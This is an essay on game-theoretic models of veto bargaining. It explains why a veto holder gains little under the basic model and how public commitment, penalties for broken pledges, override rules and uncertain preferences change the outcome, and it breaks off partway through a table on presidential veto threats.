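# How a veto holder can gain more than the status quo: commitment, reputation and delegation

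## What a veto is worth without any tactic

In veto bargaining, one party, the proposer, alone writes a proposal, and another, the veto holder, can only accept or reject it. If the veto holder rejects it, the status quo stays in force. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, count this among the most common forms of political bargaining, as when a legislature sends a bill to a president, an executive lays a treaty before a parliament that may not amend it, or a board puts a budget to the voters. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2019), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, add examples from outside legislation, such as a prosecutor who decides which charges a jury will consider and an estate agent who decides which houses to show a client.

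In the standard model, a veto holder often ends up exactly as well off as under the status quo. Nothing can change without her consent, but the proposer works out the least she will accept, offers that, and keeps the rest of the gain.

The model goes back to Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They had in mind American local finance, where a school superintendent or committee draws up a budget and residents vote yes or no. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that nobody competes with the school committee, whereas the usual theory of majority rule relied on competition between candidates to deliver the budget the median voter wanted. The median voter can therefore choose only between the committee's figure and a fall-back that the law has usually fixed in advance, such as last year's spending or no spending at all.

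### The game and its solution

Picture the possible outcomes as points on a line, say from a small budget to a large one. Each party has an ideal point on the line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it. Call the proposer's ideal point c, the veto holder's ideal point p and the status quo q. In the version that Cameron and McCarty use, a party's loss is simply the distance between the outcome and its ideal point. Both parties know all three positions. The proposer makes one proposal, the veto holder answers, and the game is over. (American presidents face a further step, in which Congress can override the veto; it is left out here.)

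We solve the game backward. The veto holder moves last, so she accepts a proposal if it lies no further from her ideal point, p, than the status quo, q, does. If q lies below p, she accepts anything from q to 2p − q, the point equally far from p on the other side. The proposer can work this out, so he proposes the point in her acceptable range nearest his own ideal point, c. When q < p < c, he proposes the smaller of c and 2p − q.

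Suppose the status quo is 0, the veto holder's ideal point is 0.4 and the proposer's ideal point is 1. The veto holder accepts anything between 0 and 0.8, so the proposer offers 0.8 and she accepts. She gains nothing, because the outcome was 0.4 below her ideal point and is now 0.4 above it. The outcome is now only 0.2 from the proposer's ideal point, down from 1.

She has no more reason to accept a proposal that leaves her indifferent than to reject it. Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters approve in a tie and say that the assumption is unimportant. A proposer who worried that she might refuse could offer 0.79 and lose almost nothing.

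For any outcome between 0.4 and 0.8, the two parties' gains over the status quo add up to 0.8, so moving the outcome within that range only shifts gain from one to the other. The proposer gets the entire gain at 0.8, while each party would gain 0.4 at the veto holder's ideal point of 0.4. That is the most any tactic could win her in this example, and using her veto without a tactic wins her none of it.

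### Three cases

The result depends on where the two ideal points and the status quo lie. In the table, the veto holder's ideal point stays at 0.4 and the proposer's at 1, while the status quo varies. The table also compares having a veto with having no say, in which case the proposer would impose 1 and leave the veto holder 0.6 from her ideal.

| Status quo | Outcome | Veto holder's gain over the status quo | Her gain over having no veto |
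|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (no deal) | 0 | 0.4 |

In the top row, the status quo is so bad for the veto holder that she would accept the proposer's ideal point. Cameron and McCarty call this the accommodating case. She gains 0.3, but not because of her veto, since the proposer would have chosen the same outcome without needing her consent. The same thing happens when her ideal point is close to his. With the status quo at 0 and the proposer at 1, Kartik and colleagues show that he proposes 1 whenever her ideal point is above one half. A veto holder at 0.7 would then end up 0.3 from her ideal point instead of 0.7.

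The middle rows are the compromising case. The proposer has to give something up, so the veto holder does better than she would with no veto, but she gets only her status quo payoff. The last row is the recalcitrant case, in which the status quo lies between the two ideal points. The veto holder wants to move it down and the proposer wants to move it up, so no proposal suits both. She keeps the status quo, which is a good deal better for her than 1.

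So a veto protects its holder well but gains her little. Miller (2000), in *Veto Games*, emphasizes the position of the status quo. If it lies far from the veto holder's ideal point, she will accept so much that the veto hardly constrains anyone, and if it lies close, the outcome has to stay close as well. A veto is also much more effective for limiting something than for expanding it. A president who wants a larger budget than Congress does cannot get it by threatening to keep an even smaller one. Cameron and McCarty cite work by Kiewiet and McCubbins on US appropriations, which found that the veto gave presidents considerable power when they wanted to cut spending and much less when they wanted to raise it.

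In the compromising case, a worse fall-back for the veto holder means a worse deal. When the status quo falls from 0.2 to 0, the outcome moves from 0.6 to 0.8, further from her ideal by the same amount. Romer and Rosenthal found this effect in public budgets. In one of their examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can get voters to approve for the new one, although in ordinary cost-benefit analysis the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. Voters may even be better off if a school board can levy some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with no school money at all. For the same reason, Romer and Rosenthal were sceptical of "zero-base" budgeting, a proposal then before Congress that would have required federal programmes to justify their spending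 from nothing every five years. If most legislators want to keep a programme, a fall-back of zero strengthens the agency that writes the budget request.

They also proposed a way to test the theory. An Oregon school district could raise a certain sum without a vote, based on its spending in 1916. Districts with a low base had to seek voters' approval each year, and if the vote failed they had little to fall back on, often nothing. If the model is right, those districts should spend more than otherwise similar districts with a high base. If competition delivers what the median voter wants, the base should make no difference.

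Laboratory evidence gives some reason not to take the zero gain in the compromising case too literally. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Cameron and McCarty summarise a large literature in which proposers typically offer more than they need to in theory, and responders sometimes reject stingy offers that they should in theory accept. The reasons are in dispute. The ultimatum game only resembles the compromising case, though, and when they wrote, Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work by political scientists on veto games. If people do resent a stingy offer enough to reject it, the proposer has to offer more to make up for the resentment, which would weaken the result but not remove the proposer's advantage.

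### Why nobody vetoes anything

In this model the veto is never used. The proposer knows what the veto holder will accept, so he has no reason to propose anything else. If nothing she would accept would make him better off, he makes no proposal.

Miller compares a short-sighted legislature with one that looks ahead. The short-sighted one passes the bill it likes best, regardless of what the president thinks. In the running example, it would pass 1 and the veto holder would reject it, because 1 is 0.6 from her ideal point and the status quo is only 0.4 away. The outcome would stay at 0, even though both sides would have preferred anything strictly between 0 and 0.8. The legislature that looks ahead passes 0.8, and the veto holder signs it. Without a veto the outcome would have been 1, so the veto has changed the outcome without being used. Miller calls this the "rule of anticipated reactions".

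Counting vetoes is therefore a poor way to measure what a veto is worth. Cameron reports in *The Presidential Veto* that US presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of enactments between 1945 and 1992. That figure is compatible with the veto shaping many bills or very few. The model cannot explain why there were any vetoes at all, because its proposer never misjudges the veto holder.

### Why holding out does not help

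The veto holder could ask for more by announcing that she will reject anything above 0.5. If the proposer believed her, he would offer 0.5, since that is still far better for him than 0. But he might test her by offering 0.8, or 0.7, which is slightly better for her. Accepting 0.7 leaves her 0.3 from her ideal point, while rejecting it leaves her 0.4 away, so she will want to accept despite her threat. Miller notes the same temptation for presidents, who typically have an incentive to go back on a veto threat once Congress has defied it.

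A threat is credible if the other side expects it to be carried out when tested. The veto holder's threat is not credible, and the proposer can see this before he writes his proposal.

The distinction matters in game theory because a weaker standard, Nash equilibrium, would allow the threat to work. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing its own plan while the other's plan stays the same. Suppose she plans to reject everything above 0.4 and he proposes 0.4. He cannot do better against her plan, and she has her ideal outcome, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But it depends on a rejection that she would not carry out. Reinhard Selten's subgame-perfect equilibrium requires each plan to make sense at every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. The only outcome that meets this requirement is 0.8. Excluding threats that are not credible was central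 to the work for which Selten received the 1994 economics prize in memory of Alfred Nobel, according to the University of Bonn's *Prof. em. Dr. Dr. h. c. mult. Reinhard Selten*.

Primo (2002), in *Rethinking Political Bargaining*, found that the veto holder does no better when the proposer has to come back after a rejection. Regardless of the number of rounds or the patience of the parties, the outcome is the one Romer and Rosenthal derived for a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Their result therefore extends to more realistic settings, such as a legislature that can pass a revised bill the month after a veto.

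Two rounds are enough to see why. If the veto holder rejects the first offer, the status quo lasts for a round and the proposer tries again. Once she accepts an offer, it stays in force for good. Suppose she counts a loss in the second round at 90 percent of the same loss in the first. The second round is the last, so it is the same as the original game: he offers 0.8 and she accepts. If she rejects in the first round, she loses 0.4 under the status quo and then another 0.4 under the second-round deal, which she counts as 0.36, for a total of 0.76. Accepting 0.8 in the first round gives her the same total loss, while accepting 0.7 would reduce it to 0.57. Her limit in the first round is therefore also 0.8, and he has no reason to offer her anything better. A different discount would scale the losses from accepting and rejecting equally, so her limit would stay the same. The same reasoning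 applies with three rounds or a hundred.

Without a final round, this argument has no starting point. But Primo shows that players here still cannot sustain other bargains by rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad, although they can in many games that go on indefinitely. The reason is that "each player (implicitly) has veto authority over the policy outcome". The proposer can decline to propose and the veto holder can reject, so neither can push the other below the status quo as a punishment or force a reward through. Cameron and McCarty mention one exception, a veto holder who does not discount the future at all, but treat it as a technical curiosity. One practical implication of Primo's result is that term limits may do little to weaken a president's veto, since a longer horizon does not strengthen it.

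The veto holder therefore lacks a way to make a threat to reject believable, and more chances to reject do not give her one. The proposer already knows her preferences, so he learns nothing from a rejection, and she is just as willing to accept 0.8 the next time.

Each of the three tactics changes an assumption of this argument. Commitment, such as a public pledge with a penalty for breaking it, takes away the veto holder's freedom to accept later what she has said she will reject. In Miller's model, a president who can bind himself this way may get his own ideal point. Reputation depends on the proposer not knowing her preferences. Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) explain in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that she may then reject a proposal she prefers to the status quo in order to draw out one she likes more. Delegation gives the veto to an agent, so the proposer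 has to satisfy someone who may be harder to please than she is.

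## Publicly binding an acceptance threshold

The veto holder's threat to reject anything above 0.5 failed because she would still want to accept 0.7 once it was offered. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, found the same difficulty in bargaining generally and argued that a party can escape it by visibly and permanently giving up the freedom to settle for less. In bargaining, he wrote, "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that Selten and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether people can make firm commitments.

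In Schelling's example, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and he would like the seller to believe that he will not pay more than $16,000. If the seller knows what the house is worth to him, just saying that he won't pay more is no use. If he likes the house because it is near his business, he could make the claim true by moving the business, but then he would be no better off than if he had paid the higher price. Instead, he makes a bet with a third party, signing an enforceable contract under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $19,000 he would gain $1,000 on the house and lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would refuse. The seller can see this and prefers $16,000 to no sale, so the house sells for $16,000 and the buyer does not forfeit the $5,000.

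The buyer must be unable to cancel the bet, and the seller must know about it and understand it. If the seller doesn't, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. The buyer must also commit before the seller does. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind absolutely. The buyer wins there by vowing to pay no more than $16,000, unless the seller has already shouted "$19,000, cross my heart".

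For a veto holder, being first means pledging before the proposer has settled on a proposal. Schelling uses the accident-law term "last clear chance" for the position of whoever can still prevent a bad result. If Congress attaches an unwelcome provision to a bill at the end of a session, the president has the last clear chance to save the bill. A pledge at that point comes too late, because nobody has time to write another bill and the president must still choose between 0.8 and 0. If the president pledges before drafting begins, the proposer has the last clear chance.

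Real commitments are usually less clear-cut than the bet. Schelling describes union officials who want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They persuade their members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that negotiators who come back with much less must be incompetent. The officials then cannot accept much less without risking their positions, and management can see that. Governments do something similar when their public statements before international talks turn opinion at home against any concession. Schelling adds that an observer can seldom tell whether such a tactic is calculated, instinctive or accidental.

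### What full commitment wins

Miller adds a step to the start of the veto game. Before the legislature acts, the president announces which bills he will sign and which he will veto, and he cannot go back on it. The legislature can then either meet his terms or keep the status quo, so he should demand the outcome he likes best among those the legislature prefers to the status quo.

If the proposer prefers the veto holder's ideal point to the status quo, she gets her ideal point. In the running example, she announces that she will reject anything above 0.4. Complying leaves the proposer 0.6 from his ideal point, while defying her leaves him with the status quo, 1 away, so he proposes 0.4. She gains 0.4, the most she could, and his gain falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The table applies Miller's result to the four earlier cases, with her ideal point at 0.4 and the proposer's at 1.

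| Status quo | Outcome with a bare veto | Outcome with full commitment | What commitment adds for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 (no deal) | 0.6 (no deal) | 0 |

Commitment helps the veto holder most in the top row, where the veto alone had no effect. The bad status quo now works in her favour, because the proposer must choose between it and her terms. In the last row, the two sides want to move in opposite directions, so no announcement can help her.

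The veto holder's ideal point may also be further than the proposer is willing to go. Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal point is 0.3 and hers is 1. With a bare veto, he proposes 0.3 and she accepts, since 0.3 is closer to 1 than 0 is. But he prefers anything between 0 and 0.6 to the status quo, so if she commits publicly to rejecting anything below 0.59, he will propose 0.59. A president who wants a larger budget than Congress does is in the same position as this veto holder. A bare veto cannot help him, but Miller points out that with commitment he can get Congress to appropriate more than it wants.

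In effect, the veto holder now makes the take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested whether people use this power. In each of 16 rounds, 288 students in Jena bargained in pairs over 12 euros, always with a new partner. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. Some pairs played an ordinary ultimatum game. In others, the responder first set a minimum, which the proposer saw, and could not later accept less. In theory, self-interested responders who can do this should demand 10 euros and get it.

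No responder tried for the whole gain. Most demanded about half of the 12 euros, although a few proposers in the ordinary game claimed 10 or more for themselves. Even so, by the last round, responders who could commit were earning about 2.30 euros more than those who could not. Little of this came at the proposers' expense, since their late-round earnings were about the same in both versions. Responders gained because pairs agreed more often, by about 21 percentage points, and each failure to agree wasted 10 euros. Proposers could see from the minimum what would be acceptable, so fewer of them made offers that responders turned down. Chlaß and Miettinen think responders held back because leaving the proposer room for an equal share can bring goodwill, while claiming nearly everything may provoke the proposer into wrecking the deal. The experiment is good evidence that commitment helps a responder,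 but it leaves open how proposers would have reacted to a demand for the whole gain.

### When breaking a pledge has a price

Few veto holders can make it impossible for themselves to accept a proposal. A president can always sign a bill, but a public promise not to sign can make doing so politically damaging. Ingberman and Yao (1991) showed in *Circumventing Formal Structure through Commitment* that a "clear-cut" promise can offset the advantage that Congress has from writing the bills.

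*Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric* (Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann, 2000) describes a model in which the president pledges to veto every bill outside a certain range. If he signs such a bill anyway, he incurs a fixed penalty, k, no matter how small the breach. "No new taxes" is a pledge of this kind, since any new tax breaks it. Both sides know the size of the penalty. The paper found that a rival model fits presidents' veto threats better than this one.

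In the running example, rejecting a proposal leaves the veto holder 0.4 from her ideal point. If she accepts a proposal x above 0.4 that she pledged to reject, she ends up x − 0.4 from her ideal point and also bears the penalty k. She will break her pledge if x − 0.4 + k is no more than 0.4, so she will accept any such x up to 0.8 − k.

With a penalty of 0.1, the veto holder would break a pledge to accept any offer up to 0.7, but none above it. If she pledges to reject everything above 0.7, the proposer offers 0.7, and she accepts without breaking her word and gains 0.1. If she instead pledges to reject everything above 0.4, the proposer still offers 0.7. She accepts, because being 0.3 from her ideal point plus the penalty of 0.1 is no worse for her than the status quo. The outcome is the same as with the modest pledge, but the penalty cancels her gain. To make a pledge at 0.4 hold, she needs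 a penalty of 0.4. A larger penalty gains her nothing more, because she already has her ideal outcome.

So up to that point, a veto holder can gain exactly as much as she would lose by breaking her word, provided she asks for no more than that. Schelling's house buyer, who wants to save $4,000, likewise has to bet at least $4,000. If he bet only $3,000, the seller could charge $17,000, and the buyer would pay it, lose the bet and gain nothing.

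A pledge that asks for even slightly too much gains the veto holder nothing. If the penalty for breaking it is 0.1, a pledge at 0.7 gains her 0.1, but a pledge at 0.69 gains her nothing. She therefore has reason to be cautious when she is unsure how large the penalty will be. Suppose it may be 0.1 or 0.2, and the proposer will know which before he makes his offer. A pledge at 0.7 gains her 0.1 in either case. A pledge at 0.6 gains her 0.2 if the penalty is 0.2 and nothing if it is 0.1, so it is the better choice only if the larger penalty is more likely than not.

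Ingberman and Yao also considered a "diffuse" commitment, where the penalty grows with the size of the breach. This is worse for the veto holder. Suppose the penalty equals the size of the breach and she pledges to reject everything above 0.4. The proposer offers 0.6, which is 0.2 from her ideal point and brings a penalty of 0.2, so she is just willing to accept. The outcome is closer to her ideal point than the 0.8 she would have got without a pledge, but the penalty cancels the whole improvement. A different threshold would not help. Because the penalty for a small breach is tiny, the proposer can always go slightly above the threshold, and can keep going until she has no gain left. Cameron and colleagues conclude that in this situation a president would choose a clear-cut commitment instead.

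This agrees with Schelling's observation about how people actually commit themselves. He found it hard to imagine a really firm commitment to a wage of $2.07½, since a slightly different figure would do almost as well. A round number makes a firmer commitment, and a principle that produces the number, such as profit sharing or a rise in line with the cost of living, makes a firmer one still, because others can see when a negotiator gives way on it.

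People may also choose penalties that are too small, even when they can set them freely. *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023) studies an ultimatum game in which responders announce a minimum and choose how much they would lose by accepting less. Fewer than 40 percent chose a loss big enough to make the minimum fully credible, although proposers were more likely to give in when responders did so. A responder who announces a minimum of 6 and a loss of 4, for example, would still be willing to accept 4.

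### Pledges that may not hold

The models so far assume that both sides know how binding the pledge is, but often neither does. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* gives the example of Greece's negotiations with its creditors in 2015. In May the prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, told Greeks there was no chance that his government would back down on pensions and labour rules. In July, in return for an 86 billion euro rescue, he signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all the "red lines" he had announced, including those two. Most observers had not expected him to hold to them.

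Tatur lists reasons why such a commitment may not hold. The people whose good opinion is at stake may never hear of the breach, or may accept an excuse for it. The person who made the commitment may not mind breaking it when the time comes. A contract may prove unenforceable. The other side usually cannot tell in advance whether the commitment will hold.

Even so, a weak pledge can be worth making. Suppose the proposer thinks there is one chance in four that the veto holder cannot go back on her word. If she has pledged to reject everything above 0.4, her ideal point, he can offer 0.4 and gain 0.4 for certain. Or he can offer 0.8, which she will accept three times in four, for an average gain of 0.6. So he offers 0.8, and she gains nothing whether the pledge binds or not. But if she has pledged to reject everything above 0.61, he offers 0.61, because a certain gain of 0.61 beats an average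 of 0.6. She then gains nearly half of what full commitment would give her, even though her pledge would probably not have held. If the chance that it binds were one half or more, she could ask for her ideal point.

The same example shows how deadlock can arise when only one side makes proposals. The proposer knows the overambitious pledge may be genuine but tests it anyway, because the odds favour him. One time in four the pledge is genuine, and both sides are left with the status quo.

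### When a veto can be overridden

Congress can enact a bill over an American president's veto with two-thirds of each house. In the model, Congress can therefore pass, without the president's consent, any bill that the legislator who completes the two-thirds prefers to the status quo. The override limit is the furthest such bill from the status quo. The president's ideal point is still 0.4, Congress's is 1 and the status quo is 0.

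| Override limit | Outcome with a bare veto | Outcome with full commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With the limit at 0.3, Congress could defy the president only by passing a bill that it likes less than 0.4. Miller shows that the possibility of an override then makes no difference, and the president gets his ideal point. With the limit at 0.9, Congress doesn't need his approval, and Miller finds that no threat can improve the result. The veto then doesn't protect the president from an outcome 0.5 from his ideal point, which is worse for him than the status quo.

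Cameron and colleagues work through the case in the middle row. Without a pledge, Congress passes 0.8 and the president signs. If a pledge makes the penalty for signing 0.8 too high, Congress needs a two-thirds majority to override his veto, and the best bill it can pass that way is 0.6. If he has promised to veto everything above 0.4, he vetoes this bill, Congress overrides him, and 0.6 becomes law. He has kept his promise, so he incurs no penalty, and he prefers 0.6 to both the status quo and the 0.8 he would have signed.

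The possibility of an override also makes a pledge worthwhile when its penalty grows with the size of the breach. Without an override, such a pledge moved the outcome to 0.6, but the penalty cancelled the veto holder's entire gain. With an override, the president can veto 0.6 and let Congress enact it anyway, so he gets the better outcome without breaking his word. Vetoes can therefore occur even when nobody has misjudged anybody, which the basic model could not explain.

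### Enforcers, audiences and excessive demands

Schelling noticed in his own example that a pledge resting on a contract can be undone. The seller can offer a modest sum to the person who took the bet in return for releasing the buyer from it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 if that person refuses. At that price the buyer has kept to the terms and the person who took the bet collects nothing, so that person should accept the offer. The buyer is then free to pay more, and the seller knows it, so the two are in the same bargaining position as before the bet.

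This works because a forfeited bet only moves money from one person to another, so the three of them together lose nothing by cancelling it. Schelling suggests betting with many people at once, so that it is too difficult to bring them all into the negotiation. He also imagines firms that specialise in holding such contracts and whose business depends on never renegotiating one. A politician who has made a promise to the electorate is already in a similar position, since the proposer cannot assemble the voters and persuade them to release her. A promise to a single coalition partner is more vulnerable, because the proposer can offer the partner something in return for releasing her.

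Schelling points out that a public promise depends on an audience that knows both what the negotiator promised and what she finally accepted. If either is secret, she can give way unnoticed, and the other side knows it. A party whose opponent has an attentive public may therefore try to hold the talks in private. He may also change what is under discussion so that nobody can compare the result with the promise, for instance by replacing part of a wage rise with fringe benefits that have no clear cash value.

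A proposer in veto bargaining writes the text, so he can make a breach of the veto holder's pledge hard to recognise. Suppose she has pledged to reject everything above 0.4 and would normally suffer a penalty of 0.4 for breaking her word. If he drafts a proposal that only specialists recognise as a breach, the penalty may fall to 0.1, and he can then offer 0.7. Schelling notes that a negotiator who has decided to retreat will welcome such ambiguity because she needs an excuse. Until she decides to retreat, the ambiguity harms her, because her pledge is only as strong as other people's ability to recognise a breach.

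A proposer who never learns of the pledge will not respond to it. Schelling observes that a party can sometimes protect himself from a threat by being out of reach when the other side would have to communicate it. This works only if the veto holder has not yet bound herself. If she has, and he makes his proposal without knowing it, both may lose.

A pledge can also demand more than the proposer is prepared to give. This cannot happen in the running example, where the proposer prefers even a small move away from 0 to no move, but it can happen to the president who wants a larger budget. Congress would accept a budget of up to 0.6, and the president does best by demanding almost exactly that. If he has overestimated Congress's ideal point and demands 0.7, Congress prefers to leave the budget at 0. The best pledge is right at the point beyond which Congress prefers deadlock, so a president who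 is unsure where that point is should stay well below it.

### When the proposer commits as well

So far only the veto holder has bound herself, but the other side may be able to do the same. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter, each making a vow that takes effect when signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and if their terms are incompatible, they lose a deal that both wanted.

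Crawford (1982) modelled this formally in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. Two parties make demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each party privately learns how damaging it would be to back down, then decides whether to do so. If both hold firm, there is no deal. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, summarise Crawford's finding that when an attempt to commit has only a small chance of success, both sides make aggressive, incompatible demands in the only equilibrium. Weak commitments do not prevent conflict, because each side hopes that its own will hold and the other's will not.

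*Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) assumes that attempting to commit slightly reduces a party's payoff. If attempts never fail, three outcomes are possible. In two of them one side takes everything, and in the third there is a high probability of conflict. If attempts can fail, the only outcome is that both sides try to claim everything, and they clash whenever both attempts succeed, which happens 64 percent of the time if each attempt has an 80 percent chance of success. A party whose opponent has successfully claimed everything gets nothing anyway, so it loses little by having made the same claim. If the opponent's attempt fails and its own succeeds, it gets everything.

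Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, is more optimistic. In his model, a party that backs down suffers a penalty that grows with the size of its concession. The other side can therefore give way to a moderate demand with little penalty, but it holds firm against an extreme one. Parties who know each other well, and would renegotiate any plan that was bad for both, agree at once. Others may start with extreme demands and soften them over several rounds. When the penalties for conceding are very large, the split depends on how the two sides' penalties compare and on how patient they are.

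In all three models, both sides make demands and either can accept the other's. A veto holder cannot make proposals, which changes what the proposer can gain by committing himself. Suppose he expects her to pledge to reject everything above 0.5, and at the same moment he binds himself to propose nothing lower than 0.5. If she pledges at 0.4 instead, they are deadlocked, although he would have been willing to offer 0.4. If she pledges at 0.6, he offers 0.6, as he would have done without binding himself. So committing can only hurt him. Chlaß and Miettinen prove this for the ultimatum game. Any matching pair of commitments is an equilibrium if each side is certain of the other's, but if there is any doubt, the proposer does better to wait for her pledge. Miettinen and Vanberg likewise note that commitments are valuable only to the responder.

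The clashes that Crawford and that Ellingsen and Miettinen predict do not carry over to a game with one proposer and one veto holder, at least when the proposer understands his position. Dutta's account of how the two sides' demands converge does not carry over either, but a party still gains from having a high cost of backing down, as Dutta finds and the penalty example showed.

The proposer gains from committing if he does so first and the veto holder sees it. If he can bind himself to propose nothing below 0.8, she again has to choose between 0.8 and the status quo. Miller describes a version of this in which members of Congress could agree to override every veto, whatever they thought of the bill, making the president's veto worthless. But the agreement would be hard to sustain, because the members with the deciding votes on a given bill might prefer to side with the president. They would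 then have reason both to break the agreement and not to renew it.

In a further version of their experiment, Chlaß and Miettinen let both sides commit at the same time. Proposers did commit, although in theory they had nothing to gain from it. Both sides increasingly committed to an equal split, and by the last rounds almost every pair agreed. But an equal split is an obvious point of agreement when dividing 12 euros. Two parties who disagree about a treaty or a budget may have no such point, and their commitments could be incompatible.

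Deadlock is more dangerous when there are several veto holders. If two must agree to a division of 12 euros and each has pledged to accept no less than 7, the proposer cannot satisfy both, even if he keeps nothing. Miettinen and Vanberg study a group that must agree unanimously, with a proposer drawn at random in each round. Before the draw, every member can try to commit to a minimum share, and each attempt has some chance of failing. An equilibrium with costly delay always exists. Agreement without delay is possible only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough.

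In Miettinen and Vanberg's model, all delay disappears if the group can act without one of its members. A member who demands too much is then left out of the majority, so members compete to be included. Miettinen and Vanberg see their result as support for the European Union's plans to take fewer decisions by unanimity. They cite the Turkish president's public statements in 2022, before Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO, as an apparent example of public commitment. Every NATO member has a veto, and observers took the statements as an attempt to win concessions from the United States and other members.

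### What a failed pledge costs

In the running example, a failed pledge leaves the veto holder no worse off than having a veto without a pledge. Without one, she would have accepted 0.8, which is worth exactly as much to her as the status quo. If the proposer tests her pledge and she keeps it, the status quo remains. If she breaks it, the proposal must be worth at least as much to her as the status quo, even after the penalty. Only the proposer is hurt by a deadlock, because he loses the 0.8 he would otherwise have gained.

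This changes when a veto without a pledge would have left her better off than the status quo. Suppose the status quo is −0.5. Without a pledge from her, the proposer offers 1, and she gains 0.3 by accepting. If she pledges to reject everything above 0.4 and the penalty for breaking her word is only 0.1, he still offers 1 and she still accepts, but the penalty reduces her gain to 0.2. With a penalty of 0.5, he has to come down to 0.8, but accepting that offer still breaks her pledge, and the penalty cancels her gain. If she had instead pledged to reject everything above 0.8, with the same penalty, he would have made the same offer, and she could have accepted it without breaking her word and gained 0.5. She would also lose the 0.3 she could have gained without a pledge if the pledge led to deadlock.

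The president who wants a larger budget faces the same risk. Congress would have raised it to 0.3 on its own, so he loses that increase if his demand ends in deadlock. In practice, a veto holder may often have such a gain to lose, since proposers tend to offer more than they must. In Chlaß and Miettinen's ordinary ultimatum game, proposers offered about 40 percent of the money on average.

A deadlock also harms the veto holder if the status quo is getting worse. Suppose that in the running example her pledge has led to deadlock, and the status quo then slips from 0 to −0.2, which neither side expected. If the pledge still binds her, she is now 0.6 from her ideal point. If she has escaped it, she will accept anything up to 1, so the proposer offers 1, which is also 0.6 away. Without the pledge, she would have accepted 0.8 at the start and been 0.4 away. If both sides had expected the decline,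 the proposer would have demanded more from the beginning, so the pledge would have harmed her less. But a proposer who expects a decline also has more reason to wait for her to give in.

Breaking a pledge can also hurt a veto holder in later negotiations. Schelling warns that a concession may mark the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side sceptical of the next one. A veto holder who expects to face the same proposer again therefore has to consider this loss of credibility, even if the failed pledge left her no worse off on the matter at hand.

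## Veto threats and the record of US presidents

So far the proposer has known exactly what the veto holder wants. In practice, Congress has to estimate what a president will sign, and it sometimes gets this wrong, which can lead to a veto. The uncertainty also gives a president a reason to make threats he isn't bound to carry out, because a threat may change what Congress believes about him.

### A proposer who has to guess

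Game theorists call the veto holder's true preferences her type when the proposer does not know them. Cameron and McCarty work through a case with two types. Suppose the status quo is still 0, the proposer's ideal point is still 1, and the veto holder is either moderate, with an ideal point of 0.4, or extreme, with an ideal point of 0.2. A moderate accepts anything up to 0.8, and an extremist accepts anything up to 0.4. The proposer can offer 0.4, which both types accept, or 0.8, which gains him twice as much if she is moderate but leads to a veto if she is extreme. He should offer 0.8 if he thinks the chance that she is extreme is below one half.

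More generally, suppose the moderate's ideal point is m, the extremist's is e, and the probability that the veto holder is extreme is π. If the proposer's ideal point, c, lies beyond anything a moderate would accept, he makes the tough offer when π < (m − e)/(m − q). In the example, this threshold is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. If a moderate would accept c but an extremist would not, the tough offer is c itself, and he makes it when π < (c + q − 2e)/(c − q). For instance, if the moderate's ideal point is 0.6 instead of 0.4, he proposes 1 when π < 0.6. If even an extremist would accept c, he proposes it and there is no veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude that vetoes are more likely when the two sides' ideal points are further apart, because avoiding a veto then requires a larger concession.

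An extremist gains nothing in this example, because the mild offer is no better for her than the status quo and she vetoes the tough one. A moderate gains nothing from the tough offer either, but the mild offer gives her exactly what she wants. She would therefore like the proposer to think she is probably extreme, since he then makes the mild offer and she gains 0.4, as much as she would from full commitment, without binding herself to anything.

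### Threats that cost nothing

The veto holder could simply tell the proposer that her preferences are extreme. In *Veto Threats*, Matthews (1989) studied a game in which the veto holder speaks first, the proposer makes an offer, and the veto holder accepts or vetoes it. She faces no penalty for what she says or for going back on it.

If every veto holder told the truth about their type and the proposer believed them, the proposer would offer a moderate 0.8 and an extremist 0.4. A moderate would then do better by claiming to be extreme. So the proposer cannot simply believe such statements, and full disclosure is impossible.

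Veto holders can still convey some information, because some of them want the same thing as the proposer and have no reason to hide it. The table gives an example with four possible presidents. Congress's ideal point is 1, the status quo is 0, and Congress knows only how likely each president is.

| President's ideal point | Chance | What he says | Without talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
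| 1 | 50% | He will sign | Signs 1 | Signs 1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | Threatens a veto | Signs 1 | Signs 0.8 |
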